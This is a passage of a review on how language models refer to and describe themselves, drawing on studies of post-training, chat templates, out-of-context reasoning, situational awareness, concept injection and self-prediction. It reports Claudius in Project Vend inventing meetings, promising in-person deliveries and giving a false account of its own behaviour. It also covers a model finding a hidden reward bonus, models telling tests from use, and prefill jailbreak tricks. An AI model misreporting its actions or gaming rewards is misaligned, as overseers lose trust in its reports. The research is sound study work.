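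The model changed most when the developers trained it on example dialogues. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, then made it less likely to claim to be conscious. The released model also had a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers.

| Measure in OLMo 2 | Base model | After example dialogues | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
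| Continuations with a first-person AI statement | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Probability of "feelings" after "As an AI language model, I don't have" | 0.001 | 0.246 | 0.231 | 0.213 |
| Claims of inner life when simply asked | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |

The phrase "as an AI language model" follows a similar pattern in the training texts. It never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's corpus. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues. Šekrst had expected OLMo 2 to pick up the standard denial from web text, but the model picked it up from about 0.65 billion tokens of dialogue, after four trillion tokens of pretraining had not produced it.

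The released model's account of itself still depended on the request. When asked plainly whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 answers. When told to ignore its guidelines, it said yes in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries, with details such as walks by a river or a jog through a park.

According to Šekrst, who draws on Perry, a self-report counts as evidence only if its "I" refers to the system that produces it. (A second condition, that the reported state must help cause the report, concerns introspection.) Šekrst argues that the base models fail the first condition, but the study does not claim that the released model does. On Kaplan's account, a confused speaker's "I" still refers to that speaker. The diary could therefore consist of false statements about the model, though it could also be fiction.

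Šekrst objects to dismissing the diary as an imitation of human diaries while treating the denial of consciousness as a real report, because the denial could equally be an imitation of assistant transcripts. One possible reply is that a self-description in the assistant's turn, unlike one in the diary, could affect what the system does, because in many products software carries out commands that the model writes in that turn. Šekrst's test items asked for text and did not measure any such effect.

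The models in the study had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants have. Šekrst accepts that the results do not establish how larger models with more post-training describe themselves.

### The effect of the chat template

Removing the chat template, the markers that show whose turn it is, changed OLMo 2's self-descriptions more than any rewording of the question did. The released model's weights were the same in both conditions, but without the template the share of its continuations that contained a first-person AI statement fell from 33.8 to 5.2 per cent. Claims of inner life in answer to the plain questions rose from 8.0 to 32.4 per cent.

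The effect also appears in somewhat larger models. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight pairs of base and post-trained models with one to nine billion parameters. Another language model checked 9,600 responses for disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and for claims of experience such as "I feel". When prompts invited self-description, removing the template reduced the post-trained models' disclaimers from 53 to 36 per cent of responses and increased their claims of experience from 1 to 15 per cent.

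Maczan then looked for the difference inside three of the models. As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Maczan took a middle layer's average activations when the model was giving a disclaimer and subtracted its average activations when it was not, to get a "disclaimer direction". Without a template, adding twice this direction at every token raised the disclaimer rate from 33 to 53 per cent in Llama 8B, from 52 to 75 per cent in Gemma 9B and from 28 to 50 per cent in Qwen 7B. The template alone produced rates of 52, 75 and 40 per cent, respectively.

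The evidence for Qwen is weaker. Subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered its disclaimer rate by 10 percentage points, but when Maczan added a random direction of the same size as a control, the rate fell by 25 points. This control had little effect on the other two models.

Both studies suggest that an assistant's self-description is largely tied to the turn that the template marks as the assistant's. A researcher who leaves out the template may therefore miss a self-description that users would normally see. But a change in how often a model says "I'm just an AI" does not show whether it would act differently.

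### Acting on a description learned in training

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to Perry's puzzle. In its version of the amnesia case, the actor Brad Pitt reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, but he doesn't look for it because he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a language model might have learned how developers test models of its kind but not use this knowledge during a test, because it does not identify itself as one of those models.

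Their experiments tested an ability that they thought a model would need for this, which they call out-of-context reasoning. A model has this ability if it can use a fact from training when the prompt does not state that fact. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained base models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". They gave no examples of these chatbots' answers.
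2. They prompted the model to respond as one of the chatbots, with a question in English about the weather, for instance.
3. They checked whether it did the chatbot's task, which for Pangolin meant answering in German. The model could not write out any reasoning first.

Berglund and colleagues first trained the models on 300 copies of each description, which failed. The largest GPT-3 model scored 2 per cent across the seven tasks before this training and at most 6 per cent after it, a difference they attributed to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, the score rose to 17 per cent. Adding example answers from three other chatbots did not help without the paraphrases. When the training data included both, larger models scored higher than smaller ones.

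Models found it harder to combine two facts, and the best score was 9 per cent. In this version, the training text said that a company called Latent had made Pangolin, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. Models could also recall a description more easily than they could follow it. Even the smallest ones learned to say what each chatbot did, but they improved much less at behaving that way.

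A further experiment showed that such a fact could still influence learning. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B to write film reviews, with a reward of up to 1 for positive reviews and a hidden bonus of 10 for writing in German. After 500 training steps, models previously trained on text that included descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88 per cent of the time. Models trained on the same text without those descriptions never found the bonus.

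These tests leave out the step that Perry's shopper had trouble with, which is recognising that a description is about oneself. The prompt specified which chatbot's answer to give, so the model could succeed by predicting how Pangolin would reply, just as a novelist can write dialogue for someone else. Linking "Latent's assistant" to "Pangolin" also means matching two third-person terms for the same thing, as with Hesperus and Phosphorus. A test closer to Perry's case would describe a chatbot that the model had to recognise as itself, without a prompt assigning it that role.

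Berglund and colleagues also found that models learn some identities in only one direction. After training on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", a model was no more likely to give his name when the prompt described the mayor. If bridging beliefs have the same limitation, a model trained to say "I am Robin" might still not connect a report about Robin with itself.

GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 are old models, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The need for paraphrases may also be less of a limitation in ordinary pretraining, where the same fact appears in many wordings. Later experiments on newer models often reverse the procedure, training a model to behave in a certain way and then asking it to describe itself.

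### Describing behaviour learned in training

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as preferring risky options. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how one of these models answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries. In a follow-up, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices that gave each feature of an option a randomly chosen importance. Without seeing their earlier choices, the models could then report how much each feature counted, and further training made their reports more accurate.

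Berglund's models had to act on a description, whereas Betley's had been trained on a behaviour and had to describe it in the first person. The success of Betley's models shows that training on behaviour can change what a model says about itself. It doesn't show that the self-description guides what the model does, because training might have changed the model's choices and its descriptions separately. A researcher could test this by changing only the self-description and checking whether the model's choices change too.

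Some evidence suggests that language models often do not act in line with what they say about themselves. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites an experiment by Han and colleagues in which giving models a persona changed how they rated their own self-regulation but not the risks they took in the Columbia Card Task, a gambling game. It also cites a study that found only a weak match between models' stated attitudes to risk and their choices, even within a single session. The match disappeared when the questions and choices were in separate sessions.

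People's answers to questionnaires about risk also correlate only weakly with their behavior in risk tasks, so such a mismatch is poor evidence that a system lacks a first-person representation. Someone who says "I am cautious" may be mistaken about their character but still know whom "I" refers to.

Papers also disagree about how to interpret the models' accurate reports. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that Betley's result requires models to have privileged access to their own internals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) replies that such reports may come from learned response templates.

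### Instructions that depend on who is reading them

The Situational Awareness Dataset of Laine and colleagues (2024) tests whether a model knows facts about itself and its situation and can use them. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), the dataset contains more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes tasks from the dataset in which a model has to report facts about itself, recognise text it has written, work out whether people are testing or using it, or follow instructions that depend on what it knows about itself.

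An instruction of the last kind could be "Reply with a colour if you are a language model and with a number if you are a person." The right reply is a self-dependent action. A model might know what language models are and still reply with a number because it does not take itself to be one. It might also take itself to be one but fail to follow the two-part instruction. To help tell these failures apart, a researcher could separately ask "Are you a language model?" and give the same kind of instruction about somebody else.

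Maczan notes that in the original results, base models scored above chance on facts about their own situation, and post-trained models scored noticeably higher. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* doubts that the dataset measures situational awareness in particular, because scores on it correlate moderately with scores on a general knowledge test. It also points out that the models Phuong and colleagues tested in 2025 failed situational awareness tasks in a more constrained environment. Taking all the evidence together, the paper calls the overall picture conflicted.

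In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted some items from the dataset for a larger test and gave it to 18 models, including GPT-5. In one item, the model chooses which plan for persuading someone is more viable "for you": answering messages thoughtfully, or relying on charm, wit and beauty. The models' average score on items of this type was 62 per cent higher than chance. Li and colleagues call this gain modest compared with those on other tasks, but if every item has two options, as this one does, guessing would score 50 per cent and the models averaged about 81 per cent.

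Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the whole test, with 66.1 out of 100, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 64.2 and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode with 63.6. These figures average 15 abilities, including understanding cultural norms and planning how to move blocks, so they are not scores on the original dataset. Choosing a plan that suits a language model also takes only two of the three steps, knowing what language models can do and applying it to "you". The model does not have to carry out the plan.

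### Choosing by one's own colour

A test with a mirror does require action. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) put vision-language models, which process images as well as text, in control of a simulated body. The model saw the room from the body's viewpoint and could not see the body's colour directly. It had to find a mirror, use it to work out the body's colour, and go to the cube of the same colour. In a second condition the researchers removed the mirror, and in a third they kept it but stated the wrong body colour in the prompt.

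The table shows results for six of the eight models. The last column gives the share of third-condition runs in which the model correctly stated its own colour at least once.

| Model | Right cube, with mirror | Right cube, no mirror | Right cube, mirror and false statement | Stated right colour, mirror and false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 52% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71% | 14% | 43% | 71% |
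| GPT 5.1 | 52% | 19% | 52% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 38% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 10% | 33% | 95% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 10% | 0% | 24% | 76% |

Models often chose the wrong cube even after looking in the mirror. Ministral saw the mirror before deciding in 86 per cent of runs in the first condition but chose the right cube in only 10 per cent. The false statement had the largest effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It looked in the mirror every time but rarely gave the colour it could see there as its own, so it usually failed before it had to choose a cube. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right colour in nearly every run but still went to the wrong cube in two runs out of three.

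The difference between stating and acting is probably smaller than those last figures suggest, because a model got credit for stating its colour even if it named several colours or later changed its answer. With no mirror in the room, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right colour at some point in 76 per cent of runs and succeeded with the cubes in 52 per cent. It could only have done either by guessing or using some other cue, so recognising itself does not fully explain its 91 per cent success with the mirror.

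In a fourth condition, the room held up to six other agents, some the same colour as the model's body. The model had to find the reflection that moved when it did, as the robots in the arm-waving test had to. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right cube in 71 per cent of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 67 per cent. In a fifth condition, the models only had to name their colour, but objects partly hid the reflection, and the best score was 48 per cent.

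The third condition also shows why a prompt is a risky source of facts about the model itself. Unlike a joint-angle sensor, a prompt is not a self-specific channel. Anyone who can write to it can tell the model that it has some property, and the sentence looks the same whether or not it is true.

### The shopkeeper in the blue blazer

A model can also act on a false description of itself even when its prompt contains a true one. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the system prompt, which included the line "You are a digital agent" for the model, nicknamed Claudius, and a note that people at Andon Labs could do physical work for an hourly fee.

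On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone at Andon Labs who did not exist. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

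Whether an agent should deliver something itself or ask someone else depends on facts about the agent. Claudius had the relevant fact in its prompt, phrased as "you are", so it did not need to work out whom a third-person description referred to. It still described itself as a person and made a promise that only a person could keep. A customer who believed the promise would have waited for a delivery, and an agent that expects to deliver something itself has no reason to hire someone to do it.

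Claudius made a more ordinary mistake of the same kind when, for a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. In doing so, it acted on false information about its own business.

Anthropic does not know what set off the episode. The full history of the shop was too long for the model to process at once, so it relied partly on its own notes, and an early false statement could have influenced later ones. Human writing from pretraining may also have contributed. Šekrst's much smaller OLMo 2 model also described a human life when it wrote a diary as itself. Claudius had also been told that it was using email when it was talking to customers on the messaging service Slack.

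The episode ended when Claudius worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting, which never took place, where Anthropic's security staff explained that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was a person. Claudius repeated this explanation to employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop. Its behaviour was again right for a digital agent, but its explanation was false, so the recovery does not show that it had started relying on the true statement in its prompt.

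## Can a language model observe its own internal states?

As the mirror test showed, a prompt can give a model false information about itself. A report that depends on the model's own internal state would avoid this weakness. Suppose Robin, the travel agency's assistant, writes "I'm not certain about this platform number". If that sentence depends on something in the network that varies with how reliable the answer is, the agency can use it to decide which answers a person should check. But if Robin writes it only because assistants in its training text often do, it will appear beside right and wrong platform numbers alike and be useless for monitoring.

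Introspection means forming a report about one's own internal state that depends causally on that state. A report can be true without this dependence, so researchers need to check both whether it is accurate and whether it changes when they change the state.

### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran experiments of this kind that several groups have since repeated. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he sets four conditions for a model's description of its own state to count as introspective:

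1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its training taught it to is accurate, but its description is not grounded.
3. Internality: the state does not influence the description through text the model has already written. A model that rereads its answers, sees that they keep mentioning the sea and concludes that it is obsessed with the sea fails this condition.
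4. Metacognitive representation: the network represents the fact that it is in the state before or while it reports it. If a researcher stimulates a model to say "love" and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it may only have blurted out the word.

Lindsey's method, concept injection, resembles Maczan's experiment with the disclaimer direction. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded one layer's activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. In a new conversation, he added this vector *v* to the layer's activations *h*, multiplied by a strength α:

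*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so in some trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial succeeded only if the model said yes, named the right concept, said yes before mentioning that concept and wrote coherent text. The yes-or-no question matters for the fourth condition for introspection, that the model internally represents its own state, because an impulse to say "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey treats success as indirect evidence of such a representation and does not claim to have found the representation itself.

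Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when he injected the vector at the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's production models claimed to detect one. In a typical failure, the injected concept was "ocean" and the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the model's wording but not its answer about whether it detected an injection.

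Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine production models, but among the others, more capable models did not reliably do better. Some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests often reported injections that had not happened. Base models performed no better than chance. The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only two of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the concept. He ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

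### The mechanism behind a "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, studied what happens inside open models during this test. In Gemma 3 27B, they found "gate" features, patterns of activation that push the model towards answering no. An injected vector suppresses these gates by activating other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

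Some concept vectors may trigger detection simply because they point in a direction that makes the model say yes, but this cannot be the full explanation. Macar and colleagues found that one such direction accounted for a substantial part of the variation. If it accounted for all of it, a vector and its exact opposite could not both trigger detection. The team tested this with differences between pairs of concepts, injecting "A minus B" in one trial and "B minus A" in another. They sampled pairs in which the model had detected each concept at least 32 per cent of the time, and both versions triggered detection for 23.3 per cent of these pairs.

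The ability to detect injections came from post-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in 42.3 per cent of trials without one and about 40 per cent of trials with one, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. In OLMo 3.1, training on example dialogues did not help, but preference training reduced false alarms to about zero while leaving a moderate detection rate. Šekrst found that an earlier OLMo model began to speak as an AI after training on example dialogues. If the two models are comparable, a model can learn to speak as an AI before it can give useful answers about injections.

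Post-training also seems to hide some of the ability. Models learn to deny having thoughts, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this made them deny injections too. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, the detection rate at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and the false-alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent.

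The higher detection rate would not necessarily make the altered model a better monitor. Suppose someone tampers with 100 of 10,000 conversations. The altered model would flag about 64 of them, but also about 720 of the other 9,900, so about one alarm in twelve would be genuine. The original model would flag 11 of the 100, but if its false-alarm rate is zero, every alarm would be genuine.

### Detecting something without knowing what

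Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model detected the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that detecting an injection is different from identifying the concept. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6 and 53.9 per cent of injections but named the right concept in only 1.3 to 13.9 per cent of trials. Neither model falsely reported an injection in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

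Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answers, while its right ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at later layers. The researchers conclude that the models register a disturbance and then guess its content, and that the injection sometimes pushes the guess towards the right word.

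The researchers also asked Qwen whether a thought had been injected into another model. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, and the injected vector was in Qwen's own activations. At many layers, it said yes about as often as when asked about itself. At those layers, the answer depended on Qwen's internal state, but Qwen attributed that state to the other model.

At some earlier layers, Qwen said yes much more often about itself than in response to a third-person prompt. Lederman and Mahowald first interpreted this as a sign of direct access to its own state. They lost confidence in this after finding that the third-person prompt was much longer, and that equally long prompts about Qwen itself also produced few yes answers. With a short third-person prompt, the gap shrank but often did not disappear. At one layer and strength, injections led Qwen to say in 29 per cent of trials that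 it felt as though it had hands, though it detected injections more often than that. They still think the models can introspect to some extent, but the evidence that the models recognise a state as their own is weak.

### An altered network or a strange prompt?

Injections make a model's state unusual, but ordinary text can too. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unchanged but used a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. A model that was detecting changes to its activations should have answered no.

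Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B passed Lindsey's original test but often reported an injection in the gaslight condition. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models still could not reliably tell the two interventions apart. Llama tended to choose injection, whereas Qwen tended to say that nothing had happened. The researchers conclude that a model can pass the original test by detecting that something is odd, without detecting specifically that its activations were changed.

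They also hold that introspection in the strong sense requires a representation about another representation. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some total exceeded a threshold would give an accurate report that depended on the state, but they would not call this introspection. A robot's elbow sensor would not meet their requirement either, but the robot can still use it to decide how to move, and a threshold could similarly be enough to trigger an alarm.

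The confusion over causes is more serious when a report is used to decide how to act. An assistant should ignore a prompt that tries to make it obsessed with bread, but if someone has altered its activations, it may need to stop and call an engineer. A report that cannot distinguish these cases gives an operator reason to investigate, but not enough information to choose a response.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider?

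Privileged access means having information about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models have it. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from examples of it. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. This advantage was limited, because models struggled to predict long outputs, such as a story they would write.

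A model's advantage in predicting itself may come from similarity. Two models with similar architectures and training will often respond alike, so each can predict the other by working out what it would do itself, and every model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues tested models' knowledge of language and found that they predicted themselves no better than this similarity would explain. Lindsey thinks that language models do model themselves better than they model others, because each has its own learned abstractions, but that this does not require any awareness of their own processing.

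*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches the more positive conclusion that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, although this ability does not carry over simply from one model or task to another. Its benchmark tries to separate self-modelling from outside inference.

Some apparent successes don't require access to internal states. Ji-An and colleagues showed a model example sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then asked it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well as the model or better using only the numbers that represent the input words before the network processes them. When they built a label from randomly shuffled data, so that it no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the most common label.

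They raised the same objection to a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model had to predict how strongly its stored knowledge would compete with a false claim in the prompt. If the prompt claimed that the capital of France was Rome, for instance, the classifier received only "France" and "Rome". It predicted the label for Gemma 3 27B's stored belief with 57 per cent accuracy, compared with 48 per cent for Gemma itself.

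Researchers disagree about whether privileged access is necessary for introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025), a model correctly infers its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Comșa and Shanahan consider this a minimal case of introspection, but they exclude a model's account of how it wrote a poem or story. Song and colleagues object that a causal link between the state and the report is not enough if an outsider could reach the same answer. Privileged access may not matter to an operator who wants to know the temperature, but it does matter when the report is supposed to reveal something that observers cannot learn in another way.

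### True reports that bypass the state

The models in Plunkett and colleagues' study accurately reported their randomly chosen preferences, but they might have learned the descriptions separately from the preferences. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing and argue that tests of introspection have to rule it out. A report learned this way can stay true for a long time and then become false without warning, because changing the preferences would not change the description.

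Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a way to tell the difference. They fine-tuned Qwen3 32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. A typical question asked which of two hotels the model would prefer if it were Prometheus. Each character had a list *p* of five random weights for features such as price and noise. The researchers inferred a second list, *p̂*, from the model's choices, and in separate conversations asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature, which gave a third list, *p̃*. They then calculated:

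- decision performance, the correlation between *p̂* and *p*;
- faithfulness, the correlation between *p̂* and *p̃*.

Between 1,000 and 3,000 training steps, decision performance rose from 0.82 to 0.92 and faithfulness rose from 0.25 to 0.83, though the model was never trained to report its preferences. Removing the fine-tuning from successive layers suggested that information about the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier. The researchers suspect that this move let the model's existing mechanisms for describing things use the information.

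They then trained 32 pairs of models, one faithful and one unfaithful, and estimated how much each part of the fine-tuning contributed to choosing and to reporting. If both tasks use the same parts, the report is more likely to depend on what drives the choices. The similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. To check for a causal link, they kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as faithful ones to recover the same share of the effect.

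The scores of the two groups overlap, so the method cannot confirm that an individual model is faithful. A faithful model with a low score might even be giving true reports through a process that doesn't involve its preferences. The method also tests reports about preferences in the weights, which any instance with those weights could report equally well, rather than about the state of one running instance. Atkinson and colleagues also asked for the reports in conversations where the model had not made the choices.

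### A sense of proprioception

Proprioception is a person's sense of where their limbs are. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) proposes a digital version, in which a model reports internal facts that researchers can check exactly. The main example uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. Researchers might ask the model which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat".

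The models had never observed these facts in training, so he taught them to answer. Training changes a model's weights, and so changes the right answers, so he took each answer from the model's activations at that moment. He gave less weight to answers that a lookup table could give, since a model could learn those without using its state. The table gives results for LFM2.5, a model with 32 experts per layer, after training on one family of questions at a time. The lookup column shows the score from always giving the most common answer for the same word, layer and type of question.

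| What the model reports about a token | Chance | Lookup | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Its strongest prediction apart from the word that followed | under 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain its prediction was | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| The leading expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| The layer at which its prediction settled | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |

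A model trained only on the question about the top expert reached 70.5 per cent. The last two rows show little or no gain over the lookup table, so the models learned to report some internal facts but not others.

Geiping's results do not show that these reports come through a self-specific channel, as a joint-angle sensor's readings do. Two instances with the same weights and text will normally activate the same experts, so either could answer questions about the other. To show that a report is about one instance, a researcher needs a case where two instances have the same text but different internal states.

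The same text can naturally be routed to different experts when two experts are almost tied. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on whether the computer processes one text or several at once, can then change which expert wins. The trained model usually named one of the two tied experts, but its accuracy in identifying which one the router had used was effectively at chance. Under Geiping's own definition of proprioception, natural changes in the state should change the report even when the text stays the same, so the model would have to report this difference. When he changed the routing artificially, the models' accuracy stayed above chance in most versions of the test, but not when he replaced the top expert with a completely random one.

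Concept injection provides better evidence of a channel that carries information about one instance, because the researcher alters a single run without changing the text. If the answer changes, it must depend on that run. But the channel conveys little more than that a disturbance occurred, and Lederman and Mahowald's third-person test shows that a model may attribute the disturbance to another model.

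### Does any model act on what it reports?

Most of these experiments stop once the model has answered, but in a test by Lindsey, an earlier internal state affected whether a model accepted some words as its own. Users can sometimes write part of the assistant's turn, a trick for getting a model to do things it would otherwise refuse. Lindsey showed models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the answer. When he asked whether they had meant to say it, models usually apologised and called it an accident.

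In some trials, Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the word appeared in its turn. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Opus 4.1 then disowned the word significantly less often when he injected the vector at layers around the middle of the network. Injecting it after the word had appeared did not have this effect. The model seems to compare the word with an earlier record of what it was about to say, much as a robot can compare a sound with a copy of its own speech command. But its response was only a statement about itself, and Lindsey did not test whether a model that disowned a word would then refuse what the user was trying to make it do.

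He also found that models could change their internal states on request. When he told them to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, they represented aquariums more strongly than when he told them not to think about them. He notes that this may not require introspection, and the models were following an instruction rather than responding to something they had detected.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues claimed to find agency guided by a model's monitoring of its own beliefs. When they injected a vector for the false answer, the model's predictions about the strength of its beliefs shifted accordingly. Singh and colleagues reply that this shows only that the representation affects behaviour, as many representations do, not that the model has access to it.

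Researchers have tested for benefits in other tasks and found few. Binder and colleagues' models learned to predict their own behaviour but became no better at coordinating with copies of themselves, a task in which that knowledge should help. After training, Geiping's models claimed human attributes less often and did slightly better on some questions about their own situation, but they were about as honest and as harmful as before. None of his tests required a model to use a report about its experts to choose an action.

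A model may not need to report a state to act on it. Lindsey describes an earlier case study in which a model had a mechanism for recognising whether it had information about a person or thing, separate from the mechanisms that retrieved the information. Such a signal could lead a model to decline a question without saying anything about itself. But none of these studies measures how often a model detects something about its internal state and then acts differently because of it. A simple test would be to instruct a model to hand the conversation to a person whenever it detects an injection, and compare how often it does so with and without one.

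## What must be built into an agent that monitors itself?

An agent that detects a fault in itself also needs a way to respond. In the early 2000s, Anderson, Perlis and colleagues built programs that connected detection to response.

### The metacognitive loop

Anderson and Perlis argue in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* that expectations about themselves would have helped two machines that got stuck. One was a driverless vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race, which kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. It should have expected to move forward. The other was a satellite that controllers told to turn towards an object away from Earth, leaving out the command to turn back. They could not send the missing command because the satellite's dish no longer pointed at Earth. The satellite should have expected to hear from Earth often.

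Their metacognitive loop ("metacognitive" means concerned with one's own thinking) has three steps:

1. Note: the agent compares what happens with what it expected and registers any difference as an anomaly.
2. Assess: it looks for the anomaly in a stored list of types and chooses one of the responses listed for that type.
3. Guide: it carries out the response and checks whether the problem goes away.

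If the anomaly fits no type on the list, the agent can ask for help, try things at random, postpone the task or give up. Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues defend these general strategies in *The Metacognitive Loop*, arguing that nobody can prepare a fix for every failure.

Anderson and Perlis's group built the loop into ALFRED, a program that moves trains in response to typed requests. Given the request "Send the Metro to Boston", an earlier system replied only that it could not process it. ALFRED instead searches its knowledge base, finds nothing about "Metro" except the spelling, and asks what the word means. When the user explains that it is another name for the Metroliner, ALFRED stores the meaning and sends the train. If the user does not answer in the expected time, ALFRED repeats the question, then asks whether everything is all right, and finally stops expecting an answer.

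ALFRED bases the statement "I don't know the word" on a search of its own knowledge base, and the result determines its next action. The program runs on active logic, so it can also detect that an answer is late.

### A learner whose rewards change

Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, measured the benefit of the loop in a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take. It moved around a grid of 8 by 8 squares with rewards in two opposite corners. The program used Q-learning, which stores a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in square *s*. After each move, it updated the value as follows:

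*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α(*r* + γ max_*b* *Q*(*s*′, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*))

Here *r* is the reward the learner has just received, *s*′ is the new square, α = 0.5 sets the speed of learning, and γ = 0.9 makes later rewards count for less. The learner usually took the action with the highest value, but with probability ε = 0.05 it moved at random to explore.

After 10,000 moves, the researchers changed the rewards without warning and let the learner make another 10,000. They tested 22 such changes, 20 times each, and scored performance as the average reward per move divided by the best possible average. The standard learner adapted, but it performed worse after larger changes.

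The most sophisticated version of the loop kept track of the reward the learner expected in each place, the usual time between rewards and its average reward. It gave each anomaly a score for seriousness and responded after three anomalies:

- If the total was more than 7, it discarded everything the learner had learned and started again.
- Otherwise, it raised ε by a tenth of the total and let it fall back over 2,000 moves.

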